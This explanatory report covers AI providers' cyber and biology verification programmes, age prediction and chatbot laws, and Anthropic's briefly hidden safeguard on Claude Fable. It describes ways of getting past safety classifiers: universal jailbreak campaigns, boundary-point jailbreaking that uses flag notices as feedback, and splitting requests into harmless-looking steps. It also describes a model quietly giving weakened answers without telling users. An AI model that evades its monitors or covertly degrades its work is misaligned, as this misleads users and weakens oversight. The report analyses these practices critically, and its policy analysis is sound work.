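Logged-in users could use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default. Those who often used the high-risk functions had to verify their identity to keep that access. This rule was more lenient than a ban on all unverified users, but it would probably affect a security researcher who does this work all day sooner than an attacker who made a few careful requests.

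OpenAI applied some of these restrictions to accounts, but said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. An account-level restriction could limit the unrelated work of a programmer flagged by mistake until she verified her identity, while a request-level check would affect only the request that triggered it.

Testers showed that determined attackers could get past the monitor. In one campaign, they spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and submitted 21 attempts. Six of these worked on all six test prompts, and 14 more worked on at least four. The UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours developing a single message that produced a prohibited answer for about 78% of the requests in a test set within 200 tries.

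An attacker with a working jailbreak can bypass the limits without a verified account, while an honest, unverified researcher who won't use a jailbreak remains restricted. OpenAI replied that it could still detect successful attackers and ban them. This reply is more convincing for attackers who need 200 attempts than for those who succeed on the first.

### What verification unlocks at OpenAI

Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched with GPT-5.3-Codex, lets individuals verify their identity on a website and lets companies apply for a whole team. It covers work such as penetration testing and taking malware apart to see how it works. Verified users who keep asking for help with harmful actions can lose their access.

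In April 2026, OpenAI added more access levels and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The model refused less security work and could analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels in May:

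| Access level | Intended work | What OpenAI still blocks or prohibits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | General work and programming | Working exploits, in OpenAI's example, and other requests that trigger the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Code review, malware analysis and checking that a fix works | Stealing passwords, hiding an attack, keeping access to a hacked machine, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems |
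| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Malicious or unauthorised work |

OpenAI demonstrated the difference between access levels with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. A user asked for a working exploit to test a fix. The default service flagged the chat or offered a safer alternative, such as a tool to check for affected versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on. When the user then asked to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tested it on a local machine.

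The request to attack the website included no proof that the user owned it or had permission to test it. OpenAI relied instead on what it knew about the account. Its vetting therefore has to establish that users will attack only the systems they are allowed to, which is much harder than confirming their names.

OpenAI mainly trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and didn't intend it to be much better at hacking. The main difference for ordinary users is therefore that their model refuses more requests.

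### Fable, Mythos and Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic kept the split between the public Fable and the restricted Mythos when it released version 5.1 of both on September 1, 2026.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Opus 4.8 took over the tasks that Fable's cyber safeguards flagged, and Anthropic says this probably lowered Fable's results. These fallbacks may account for the gap of about five percentage points, though some of it could be normal variation between runs.

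With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also started allowing unverified users to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits. Penetration testing and searching compiled software for vulnerabilities still trigger a fallback to an Opus model. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had used searching for vulnerabilities as its example of an ambiguous request. Anthropic evidently decided that the benefit to defenders now outweighed the risk.

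People who need more can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. In July 2026, it had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet models, according to an earlier help page from Anthropic. In October, it expanded to three levels that also include Mythos, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Level | What it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, and confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
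| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and bank transfer networks | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a website with traffic), extortion, physical damage and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent. The classifiers may still block approved users' permitted work while Anthropic refines them.

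The checks become stricter at each level. Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity, describe their work and confirm that they protect their accounts. A company's own red team, which attacks its employer's systems to test them, must also show that the company has an established security programme and that someone with authority approves each test. Anthropic and the US government together review applications for Specialized Access.

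The cyber programme doesn't change the biology safeguards. Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology limits. The toxicologist whose question about liver damage was rerouted to Opus 5 would apply through this programme. When Fable 5.1 launched, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to open the programme to more scientists.

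### The data-retention condition

Many businesses have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the AI company doesn't store their prompts and answers. Anthropic normally requires members of the Cyber Verification Program to give up these agreements so that it can monitor for misuse. Reviewing requests afterward matters more once the classifiers let more of them through.

Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep zero retention for internal work. Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which store the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic says the system can still detect misuse, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review.

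This should work well for a bank that wants to protect its secrets and catch a rogue employee. It is a weaker check on an organisation that is planning an attack, because the attacker's own staff would review the evidence. The earlier vetting of the organisation therefore matters more.

OpenAI warns that it may also limit zero data retention for its more permissive models. It is particularly concerned about access through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about who is using the model and why.

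### Who gets left out

Both companies face the objection that they decide who may use the best tools for defence. OpenAI answers that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and says it wants to use objective criteria and automated identity checks instead of case-by-case choices. In April 2026, it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. This answer is more convincing for the basic level than for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI first offered as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure.

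Access also depends on where an organisation is based. Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to a set of US organisations, although a hospital in another country may face the same attackers. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include international partners as quickly as possible.

Independent researchers can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not its Red Team Access, so a freelance penetration tester can't qualify on her own for the level that covers her main work. A small testing firm without formal recognition, such as an industry accreditation, needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and evidence of recent work. A skilled tester who has just started a business would not meet the first two requirements.

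The biology programmes rely even more on institutions. OpenAI requires applicants to have a verifiable affiliation with an organisation and a research purpose that fits its mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* restricts access to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

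A university or drug company can supervise its staff and control dangerous materials, and OpenAI considers such safety and security measures before it grants access. An affiliation gives some evidence of oversight that a passport doesn't, which is a reason to prefer applicants from institutions. But requiring an affiliation excludes competent scientists who are between jobs or work outside a recognised institution.

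Another objection is privacy. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, notes that OpenAI's identity check uses a photo of a government-issued ID, processed by the company Persona. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical ID and may also ask for a live selfie. Some security researchers use pseudonyms because they investigate criminals or governments that might retaliate, and they may not want to hand over an ID or a selfie.

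OpenAI acknowledges that Trusted Access may not suit everyone and hopes very few users will need it. More precise checks would help people the classifiers flag by mistake, but not those who have a legitimate need for restricted work and don't want to show identification.

### What an identity check can't establish

The limits on cybersecurity and biology depend on what a user will do, but an identity check establishes only who they are. A person with a valid passport, a real employer and years of experience can still misuse an exploit. They might have good intentions when they apply and worse ones a year later. An age check at least tries to establish the user's age, which is what an age restriction depends on.

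Verification can still reduce the risk by making applicants easier to trace, which may deter some of them, and by making it harder for banned users to return. OpenAI expects the vetting to be a significant obstacle but not completely effective. It warns that its identity-checking contractor could fail or that banned users could come back under new names.

An attacker might also steal a verified account and gain its permissions. In June 2026, OpenAI began requiring individuals with access to its most permissive models to use logins that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing their password. Anthropic requires similar protection for its two higher levels and will extend this to Defense Access from December 15, 2026.

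OpenAI and Anthropic continue to monitor people after approving them. OpenAI can warn users or remove their access, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. This monitoring depends on classifiers and reviewers, so it has the same difficulty with ambiguous requests that led to the identity checks. OpenAI says false alarms can also delay the detection of real attackers by hiding them among harmless cases.

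Some attackers may never need to apply for verified access, because they could divide an operation into small steps that each look low-risk and ask for help with them separately. OpenAI lists this among the risks that remain after its safeguards and calls it "under-studied".

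## Why do minors get stricter handling, and what does the law require?

OpenAI ranks safety above privacy and freedom for teenagers. It tries to give adults as much freedom as possible without causing harm, so ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. OpenAI therefore needs to know which users are minors.

The limits on cybersecurity and biology mostly depend on what a request contains. Age-based limits apply to the whole account, so a mistake about someone's age affects every conversation until somebody corrects it.

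### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI puts users who say they are 13 to 17 straight into ChatGPT for Teens, the version of the service it launched in August 2026. But people can enter a false date of birth, so OpenAI also uses an age prediction model, which estimates from an account's behaviour whether its owner is under 18. If the model estimates that they are, that estimate overrides the date of birth they gave.

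OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which announced the system in January, lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, usage patterns over time, and the stated age. The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much each signal counts. Predictions can change, so ChatGPT may move someone into the teen version after months of treating them as an adult.

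In January, OpenAI said it would "default to a safer experience" when it wasn't confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. The current help page omits this rule but doesn't withdraw it.

OpenAI publishes no error rate. The only available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised by The Decoder, which said the system classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that would be about 12 million people. The figure emerged during a dispute over OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content in an "Adult Mode", which the company then postponed indefinitely. OpenAI may have improved the system since.

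The 12% figure doesn't measure how many adults are wrongly placed in the teen version, an error that a cautious default makes more common. Misjudging even 1% of adults would put a million of every 100 million adult users in the teen version.

The adults who have complained include paying subscribers, according to TechRadar's *Il rilevamento dell'età di ChatGPT fa cilecca*. The article suggests that people with new accounts, people active at night and people who ask about subjects that interest the young are most at risk of being mistaken for minors. It gives no measurements, so this seems to be an inference from OpenAI's list of signals.

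### What changes on a teenager's account

The main content safeguard is the "Reduce sensitive content" setting, which is on by default and which teenagers can't turn off themselves. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* says the setting makes ChatGPT more cautious about gore, dangerous viral challenges, extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay.

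OpenAI's rules for under-18s go further. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The teen version also reminds users to take breaks. If a student seems to be looking for a shortcut on an assignment, it can steer them towards Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer.

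OpenAI describes all of this as changes to responses and features. Its pages on the teen version don't mention sending a teenager's messages to a different model.

A parent can control more by linking their account to the teenager's. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the settings, which include:

- the sensitive-content safeguard, which a parent may be able to turn off without removing the other teen protections
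- memory, voice, image generation and the use of conversations to improve OpenAI's models
- quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT at all
- study hours, when new chats start in Study Mode.

Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, or if it permanently closes the account over conversations about violence. The notification describes the type of concern but doesn't include a transcript.

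These controls depend on the teenager's cooperation. The teenager has to accept the link and can undo it at any time, although the parent will find out.

### When an adult asks for a love story

Suppose a 34-year-old nurse works nights, opened her ChatGPT account two months ago and mostly uses it to help her daughter revise for exams. The age-prediction model flags her account as possibly belonging to someone under 18. ChatGPT moves her account to the teen version and sends her an email and a prompt to verify her age, which she ignores. That evening she asks for a short story about two doctors who fall in love.

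OpenAI's published rules restrict romantic roleplay, in which ChatGPT plays a character, but don't list romantic prose fiction. Fox News reports that the rules for teenagers also exclude "first-person intimacy", even when it isn't graphic, so a story told in the third person might pass. But the ban on romantic language could affect the dialogue, and the model has been told to be cautious, so she might get the full story, a tamer one or a refusal. The rules clearly forbid ChatGPT from playing one of the doctors and flirting with her.

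To appeal, she opens her account settings, sees that ChatGPT lists her as under 18, and selects "Verify age". This takes her to Persona, the company that also checks identities for OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Depending on her country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says it receives either her date of birth or "an age prediction", so if she sends only a selfie, the result may be another estimate, based on her face.

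If Persona confirms that she is an adult, her account should update within an hour, and the sensitive-content setting will turn off. She may need to ask for the story again in a new chat, because existing conversations may keep their earlier behaviour. OpenAI will no longer run age prediction on her account.

Not every adult can count on this. In January, OpenAI promised that people wrongly placed in the teen version would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age, but according to its current help page, verification "varies by account". On that page, OpenAI promises that adults like the nurse, whom a new prediction moved out of the adult version, can verify at any time. Others have to check whether the option is available, and a fault in the mobile apps has been showing it to people who can't use it.

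### California's two laws

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, covers anyone who makes a "companion chatbot" available to a user in the state. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) defines the term broadly, as any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, as well as some video-game characters and voice assistants. ChatGPT probably qualifies, because many people use it for company as well as work.

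An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to anyone, adult or child, without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must include a notice that refers them to a crisis service such as a hotline. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

The law adds three duties when the operator "knows" a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

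Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state will publish the data. The published counts won't show how many of those referrals were warranted.

SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. The law firm ZwillGen takes this to mean that simple keyword filters won't be enough, which would favour trained classifiers. However, the phrase appears in the section on annual reports and may apply only to those reports.

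The protections for minors have a weakness because they depend on whether a company "knows" a user is a minor. A company that never checks ages will know of fewer minors and so owe fewer duties. It is also unclear whether predicting that a user may be under 18 counts as knowing.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill hours after signing SB 243, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). The bill would have banned companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. No company could ensure this with current classifiers, so the bill might have amounted to a ban on chatbots for minors.

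On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide in 2025. OpenAI publicly supported the bill on the day of the signing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

Adam's Law replaces the duties SB 243 gave operators towards users they know are minors. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that every operator must either determine users' ages by specified methods or give all users the protections meant for children. Operators therefore no longer have fewer duties when they don't know a user's age.

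Operators that let children use their chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed one. Their crisis protocols must include certain actions if a child makes a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and in some cases the operators must notify parents.

The law also sets defaults that differ from OpenAI's current ones:

| Setting on a minor's account | ChatGPT in late 2026 | Adam's Law |
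|---|---|---|
| Memory between conversations | On where available | Off, with different provisions from age 16 |
| Time limits | None, unless a parent sets quiet hours | One hour at a time and two hours a day |
| Who can change these settings | The parent, while the accounts are linked | Only a parent with a linked account |

The duty to maintain a crisis protocol starts on July 1, 2027, and independent child-safety audits start on January 1, 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws*. California's Attorney General can enforce the law. Mondaq expects companies to challenge many of the new children's laws in court before they take effect.

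OpenAI's safety summaries carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. If the ban on persistent memory covers these summaries, a rule meant to stop children becoming attached to a chatbot could also make the chatbot slower to detect that a child is in trouble.

### New York and China

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, before California's SB 243. It covers systems that simulate a continuing human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about their feelings and keeping up a conversation about their personal life. This definition is narrower than California's, so the operator of a general chatbot can more easily argue that New York's law doesn't cover it.

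An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours. The 2025 text has no separate duties towards minors. The state's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services have been in force since July 15, 2026. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public. It required a person to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm.

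Under the same draft, providers would have had to switch suspected minors to a special mode and offer a way to appeal, much as OpenAI does. Minors would have needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. Regulators could have suspended services whose providers refused to correct serious violations. A draft isn't binding, and the final rules may differ on any of these points.

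### Law, company policy and contract

When users can't turn off a safeguard, it is often because the company chose to make it mandatory, not because the law requires it. SB 243 requires a crisis protocol and a referral, and New York's law also explicitly requires detection, but neither requires a change of model. A company could comply by keeping the selected model and adding a notice with a hotline number. The published summaries of Adam's Law don't mention a required model change either. China's draft, the strictest proposal, called for a human to take over, so switching to a second chatbot wouldn't have complied.

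Routing distressed users to another model was therefore OpenAI's choice. The company started doing so in September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 243 and before New York's law took effect. The lawsuits may have put pressure on OpenAI, but they didn't require this design.

Age prediction also began as a company policy. In California, Adam's Law will require operators to determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. Operators could still choose how to make the chatbot's answers meet the law's standards, such as by using a different model for children, giving the same model different instructions, or adding a filter.

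By using ChatGPT, people agree by contract to follow OpenAI's usage policies, and OpenAI can permanently close the account of anyone who breaks them. These terms allow the company to act, but they don't require it to use a particular safeguard, and they can't remove a duty that the law imposes.

A user who objects to a safeguard the company chose can complain to the company or use another service. If the law requires the safeguard, every covered competitor has to provide it too, and only legislators or the courts can change the requirement.

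### Is protection by default justified?

The best argument for default protection is that the people who most need it are unlikely to ask for it. A 14-year-old who wants a chatbot to play her boyfriend won't turn on a setting that stops it, and she may have entered a false age to avoid such a setting. OpenAI also cites child development research finding that teenagers differ from adults in impulse control, risk perception and response to peer pressure.

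Mistaking a minor for an adult can also do more harm than the reverse. An adult placed in the teen version loses some kinds of conversation until she verifies her age, while a minor placed in the adult version could lose protections during a crisis and may have no reason to report the mistake. This supports defaulting to the teen version when a user's age is uncertain, provided that adults can correct errors easily. OpenAI's limits on who can verify their age make such corrections harder.

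Privacy is the most common objection. To estimate ages, OpenAI has to analyse what people talk about and when, and adults who want to correct a mistake may have to send a company a picture of their face or passport. A PC Gamer writer, in *ChatGPT is already introducing age prediction*, couldn't decide whether it would be worse for the system to guess his age correctly or mistake him for a teenager. TechRadar reports that some users suspect OpenAI of preparing to demand identification from everyone.

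OpenAI answers that it never receives the ID or selfie, and that Persona deletes them within seven days. People can also keep using the teen version of ChatGPT without proving their age. But an adult who wants the full service has to accept either continued age prediction or an identity check, and both reduce privacy to some extent.

Another new California law may offer a less intrusive option. From January 2027, makers of phone and computer operating systems must let users enter their age during setup. When an app requests it, the system must share the user's age range, such as 13 to 15 or 18 and over. ChatGPT could use this range without analysing anyone's conversations, although its accuracy would again depend partly on people telling the truth.

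Teenagers can lose useful help too. A 17-year-old who writes romantic fiction has a reasonable use for the kind of scene the nurse wanted, but he is too young to verify as an adult. His parent can turn off the sensitive-content setting, but the ban on romantic language may remain. OpenAI describes three teenagers in Virginia who used AI to help develop a system for finding earthquake survivors by their effect on Wi-Fi signals. Under Adam's Law, a similar team might reach the two-hour limit partway through an afternoon's work unless their parents change it or the tool counts as educational.

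OpenAI replies that teenagers can still "learn, create, and explore", and that it aims neither to condescend to them nor to treat them as adults. This is fairly convincing for schoolwork, but less so for a teenager who wants to discuss a first relationship, or whose parents are part of the problem and would receive the safety notification. The teenager can avoid the notification by unlinking the accounts, but the parent learns of that too.

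Narrower rules would reduce these losses. ChatGPT applies the same content rules to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, while Adam's Law already sets different memory rules from age 16. OpenAI has started publishing tests of how its models handle sensitive requests from under-18s. Those tests can show whether the model follows the teen rules, but judging the default also requires knowing what share of adults ChatGPT treats as children, and that figure is missing.

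## Should users be told when a safeguard changes the answer?

For about two days in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had an invisible safeguard, one that deliberately made some of its answers worse and gave the user no sign of it. ChatGPT's distress router was also hard to notice, but the model identifier changed. Fable's safeguard didn't switch models, so the same model answered under the same name.

The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models, the most capable kind. The original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, gave three examples: the pipelines that feed text to a new model, the systems that spread its training across many chips, and the design of those chips. Anthropic feared that Fable would help other developers build equally risky models with weaker protections. Its terms of service already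 banned the use of Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also slow down the developers who would ignore the ban.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is a tiny share of all traffic, but it could be a much larger share of those organisations' traffic. If they sent an average amount, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to roughly 30% or more of it. If they sent ten times the average, the share would still have been at least 3%.

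### How to weaken a model without replacing it

The card named three methods as examples, without saying which of them Fable used.

The simplest method is to change the prompt. The service adds or rewrites text that the model reads before it answers, much like an injected reminder. For example, the service might tell the model to suggest only textbook techniques. The user's message still looks the same on screen.

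A steering vector changes the model's activations, the internal numbers that Anthropic's probe reads. Researchers can run a model on texts that show some trait and on texts that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, v, associated with the trait. While the model writes, the service adds a multiple of v to the activations h:

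h′ = h + αv

At α = 0, the answer doesn't change. A positive α pushes it towards the trait and a negative α pushes it away, more strongly the further α is from zero. Too large a value can make the text incoherent.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small addition to the model. In a common version, the original table of weights W stays as it is and the provider adds the product of two much smaller tables:

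W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B and A together could hold about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. A provider could train B and A to make the model less useful on one subject and attach them only when a classifier flags a request.

Getting such a safeguard to work quietly was difficult. Anthropic's revised system card reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5 and what the company calls apparent distress. The launched version did not increase those signs of distress. Anthropic expected it to have little effect beyond making the model less useful for frontier development, but the passage announcing the safeguard gave no figure for that reduction.

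### What Anthropic announced and what it hid

Some news coverage confused the hidden safeguard with Fable's ordinary fallbacks. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described Fable as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that someone using Fable to build an AI would get a less capable model by default. Both accounts are wrong about the original design. The hidden safeguard didn't reroute requests, and Anthropic told users about the rerouting Fable did do.

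Anthropic announced the fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation on launch day. It promised in its launch post that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs", and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the handover to Opus 4.8 the same day. The notices were less prominent in Claude Code, which initially recorded the switch in a log.

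The launch post left out the safeguard on model development, which appeared only in the 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, fairly calls this omission misleading. The post listed the areas that Fable's classifiers covered and said users would see a notice, so someone who read only the post had no reason to suspect that there was a fourth area where users would not be notified.

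Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* correctly separates the visible and hidden safeguards, but claims that the hidden one generated "faulty results". The card described a milder effect, in which Claude would still respond helpfully but with limited effectiveness. That could mean a slower program or a less inventive suggestion. Nothing in the card suggests that Anthropic had Fable plant bugs, though a user who received a buggy answer could not rule that out.

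### The argument for hiding it

Anthropic explained its reasoning only after the backlash, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let Anthropic release Fable quickly with "very few false positives".

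Telling users when a safeguard changes an answer can increase false positives. If a notice appears whenever the classifier flags a request, an attacker can reword the request until the notice disappears. A provider that expects this needs a wider safety margin, which means blocking more harmless requests. Without the notice, the attacker doesn't know when a rewording has worked, so the provider can use a narrower margin.

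*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a real attack of this kind, boundary-point jailbreaking, from the UK's AI Security Institute. The method improves its prompts automatically by checking whether the classifier flags each one, and it found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Without the flag, an attacker would have to judge success from the quality of the answers, which varies anyway.

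Suppose, for illustration, that Fable solves an engineering task 60% of the time at full strength and 50% of the time when weakened. Without a notice, a rival laboratory would need about 390 attempts with a new wording to tell, by the usual statistical standards, whether it had escaped the safeguard. At 10,000 tokens per answer, this would cost about $195 at Fable's launch price, and testing 1,000 wordings would cost about $195,000. With a visible notice, the laboratory could test each wording with one request.

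But the advantage shrinks as the safeguard gets stronger, because a safeguard that hinders a rival more is easier to detect. If the weakened model solved the task only 20% of the time, about 20 attempts would be enough to detect the safeguard.

Commenters on the essay disagreed about how long the weakening would stay secret. One expected a determined state or company to study the patterns for a few hours and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another doubted this, because an outsider who had never seen Fable's full-strength work on AI research would have nothing to compare it with. The second commenter has a point about subtle weakening, but a laboratory could still get full-strength answers for comparison by disguising some requests as ordinary programming, if the disguise worked.

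The essay also discusses why Anthropic didn't hide its cyber safeguards if hiding works so well. Fable could falsely report that it had searched a program and found no vulnerabilities. An attacker would learn little from this, but a hospital that believed the report might leave its systems exposed. In AI research, a misleadingly weak answer does the same kind of damage, though usually less of it.

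### The argument against

Suppose a graduate student asks Fable to speed up the code that trains a small language model on eight chips. The classifier wrongly flags this as frontier development. Fable gives her a working but mediocre solution, and after a week of tests she concludes that her method is too slow to be worth publishing. With a visible fallback, she could have reworded the request or tried another model on the first day. Like the rival laboratory, she would need hundreds of attempts to detect a subtle change, and she has fewer resources to make them.

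Others would find it hard to reproduce her result. A colleague who phrased the request differently, or whose earlier messages looked less suspicious, might get an answer that the safeguard hadn't weakened, even though both believed they were using the same model.

Hidden safeguards also make benchmark results harder to interpret. Fable scored 84.3% on the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88% for Mythos 5, the same model with safeguards lifted. Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8, which likely explains the gap. Outside testers have no such record when a safeguard is hidden. Anyone who tested Fable on machine-learning engineering that week may have also measured the safeguard's effect, with no way to separate it from the model's own performance.

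Users who don't know they were wrongly flagged also can't appeal or report the mistake. People who saw refusals from earlier safeguards did complain, and according to the essay, their complaints made Anthropic's classifiers more precise. Anthropic could also have widened the safeguard later, and users would have noticed at most that the model seemed a little worse.

The low share of traffic affected is a weaker defence than it looks, because the safeguard also makes people doubt answers to many requests it doesn't touch. The essay's author asked friends in AI safety research whether their work would trigger it. Almost none of them could tell, and they hesitated to use Fable at all. In Interconnects, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that he could not trust the model for his own profession, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier as it had elsewhere.

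Anthropic also had a commercial interest in this safeguard, since it weakened the work of potential competitors. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, as saying that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic may well have been sincere about the risk, but its rivals couldn't see when the safeguard limited their work, and a company has more reason than usual to make such limits visible when they affect its competitors.

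### The reversal

Anthropic apologised on June 10, a day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told reporters. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. It revised the system card on June 11.

It also warned users to expect more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One commenter on the essay seems to have already had one, when Claude switched to Opus 4.8 while helping to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter thought the work was very good and would not have noticed the switch without the notice. This is only one person's experience, but it supports the critics' claim that users can't rely on an answer's quality to tell whether a safeguard has acted.

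By September, Anthropic listed frontier development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. If that is roughly right, a visible safeguard can become fairly precise within a few months, and hiding it would have gained Anthropic little beyond an earlier release.

The change settled whether users would be told, but not whether Anthropic should restrict AI research at all. Willison wanted the company to drop the category entirely. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez it had another reason to keep it, which was to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up with American chips and the software that runs them. That reason applies equally whether or not users are told about the restriction. Lambert welcomed the notices but wrote that they did not fully repair the broken trust.

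### Four kinds of disclosure

Making a safeguard visible involves several separate choices. A provider can reveal that the safeguard exists, that it acted on a particular message, which category triggered it, and exactly where the boundary lies. Anthropic's reversal changed only some of these.

| What users could learn about the model-development safeguard | At launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
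| That it exists | Yes, in the system card | Yes |
| That it acted on this message | No | Yes |
| Which category fired | No | Yes, through the API |
| The exact boundary | No, only examples | No, only examples |

Telling users that a safeguard exists helps them choose a model and judge its limits. It helps an attacker very little, especially when the terms of service already ban the activity. But on its own, it can leave honest users less informed than they would like. Anthropic had told every AI researcher that Fable would weaken some answers, without telling them which. Saying nothing would have been far more deceptive, and would have spared researchers from worrying about their answers only until somebody discovered the safeguard.

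Users' interests and the provider's security really conflict over notices on particular messages. Users need the notice so they can discard a result, try another model or report a mistake, but attackers need it to test their next wording. The case for giving the notice is stronger because a provider can slow down probing in other ways, such as limiting how often an account triggers the classifier, charging for flagged requests or closing the account. The graduate student has no other way to find out what happened. Anthropic had also accepted the risk of probing for its cyber and biology safeguards, where a successful jailbreak could do much more harm.

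A provider could compromise by delaying the notice, for instance by sending a weekly list of affected messages. This would deny an automated attack immediate feedback and still let researchers correct their results. The student would lose a week, though, and someone who needed the answer that day would not benefit.

Naming the category that triggered the safeguard helps the user decide what to do next. If a biologist asks for help training a language model on protein sequences, either the biology classifier or the frontier-development classifier might flag her request. She could apply for verified access to looser biology limits, but that would help only if the biology classifier flagged it. An attacker learns less from the category because he usually knows what his request was about, although if the request covers several topics, the category does show him which part to disguise.

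There is a stronger case for withholding the detailed rules, the threshold and the score for each message, because attackers would gain far more from them than users would. An attacker who saw the scores could tell when a new wording had come closer to passing, even though the classifier still blocked it, and could use that to improve the next attempt. An ordinary user would gain almost nothing from learning that a message scored 0.62 when the threshold was 0.60.

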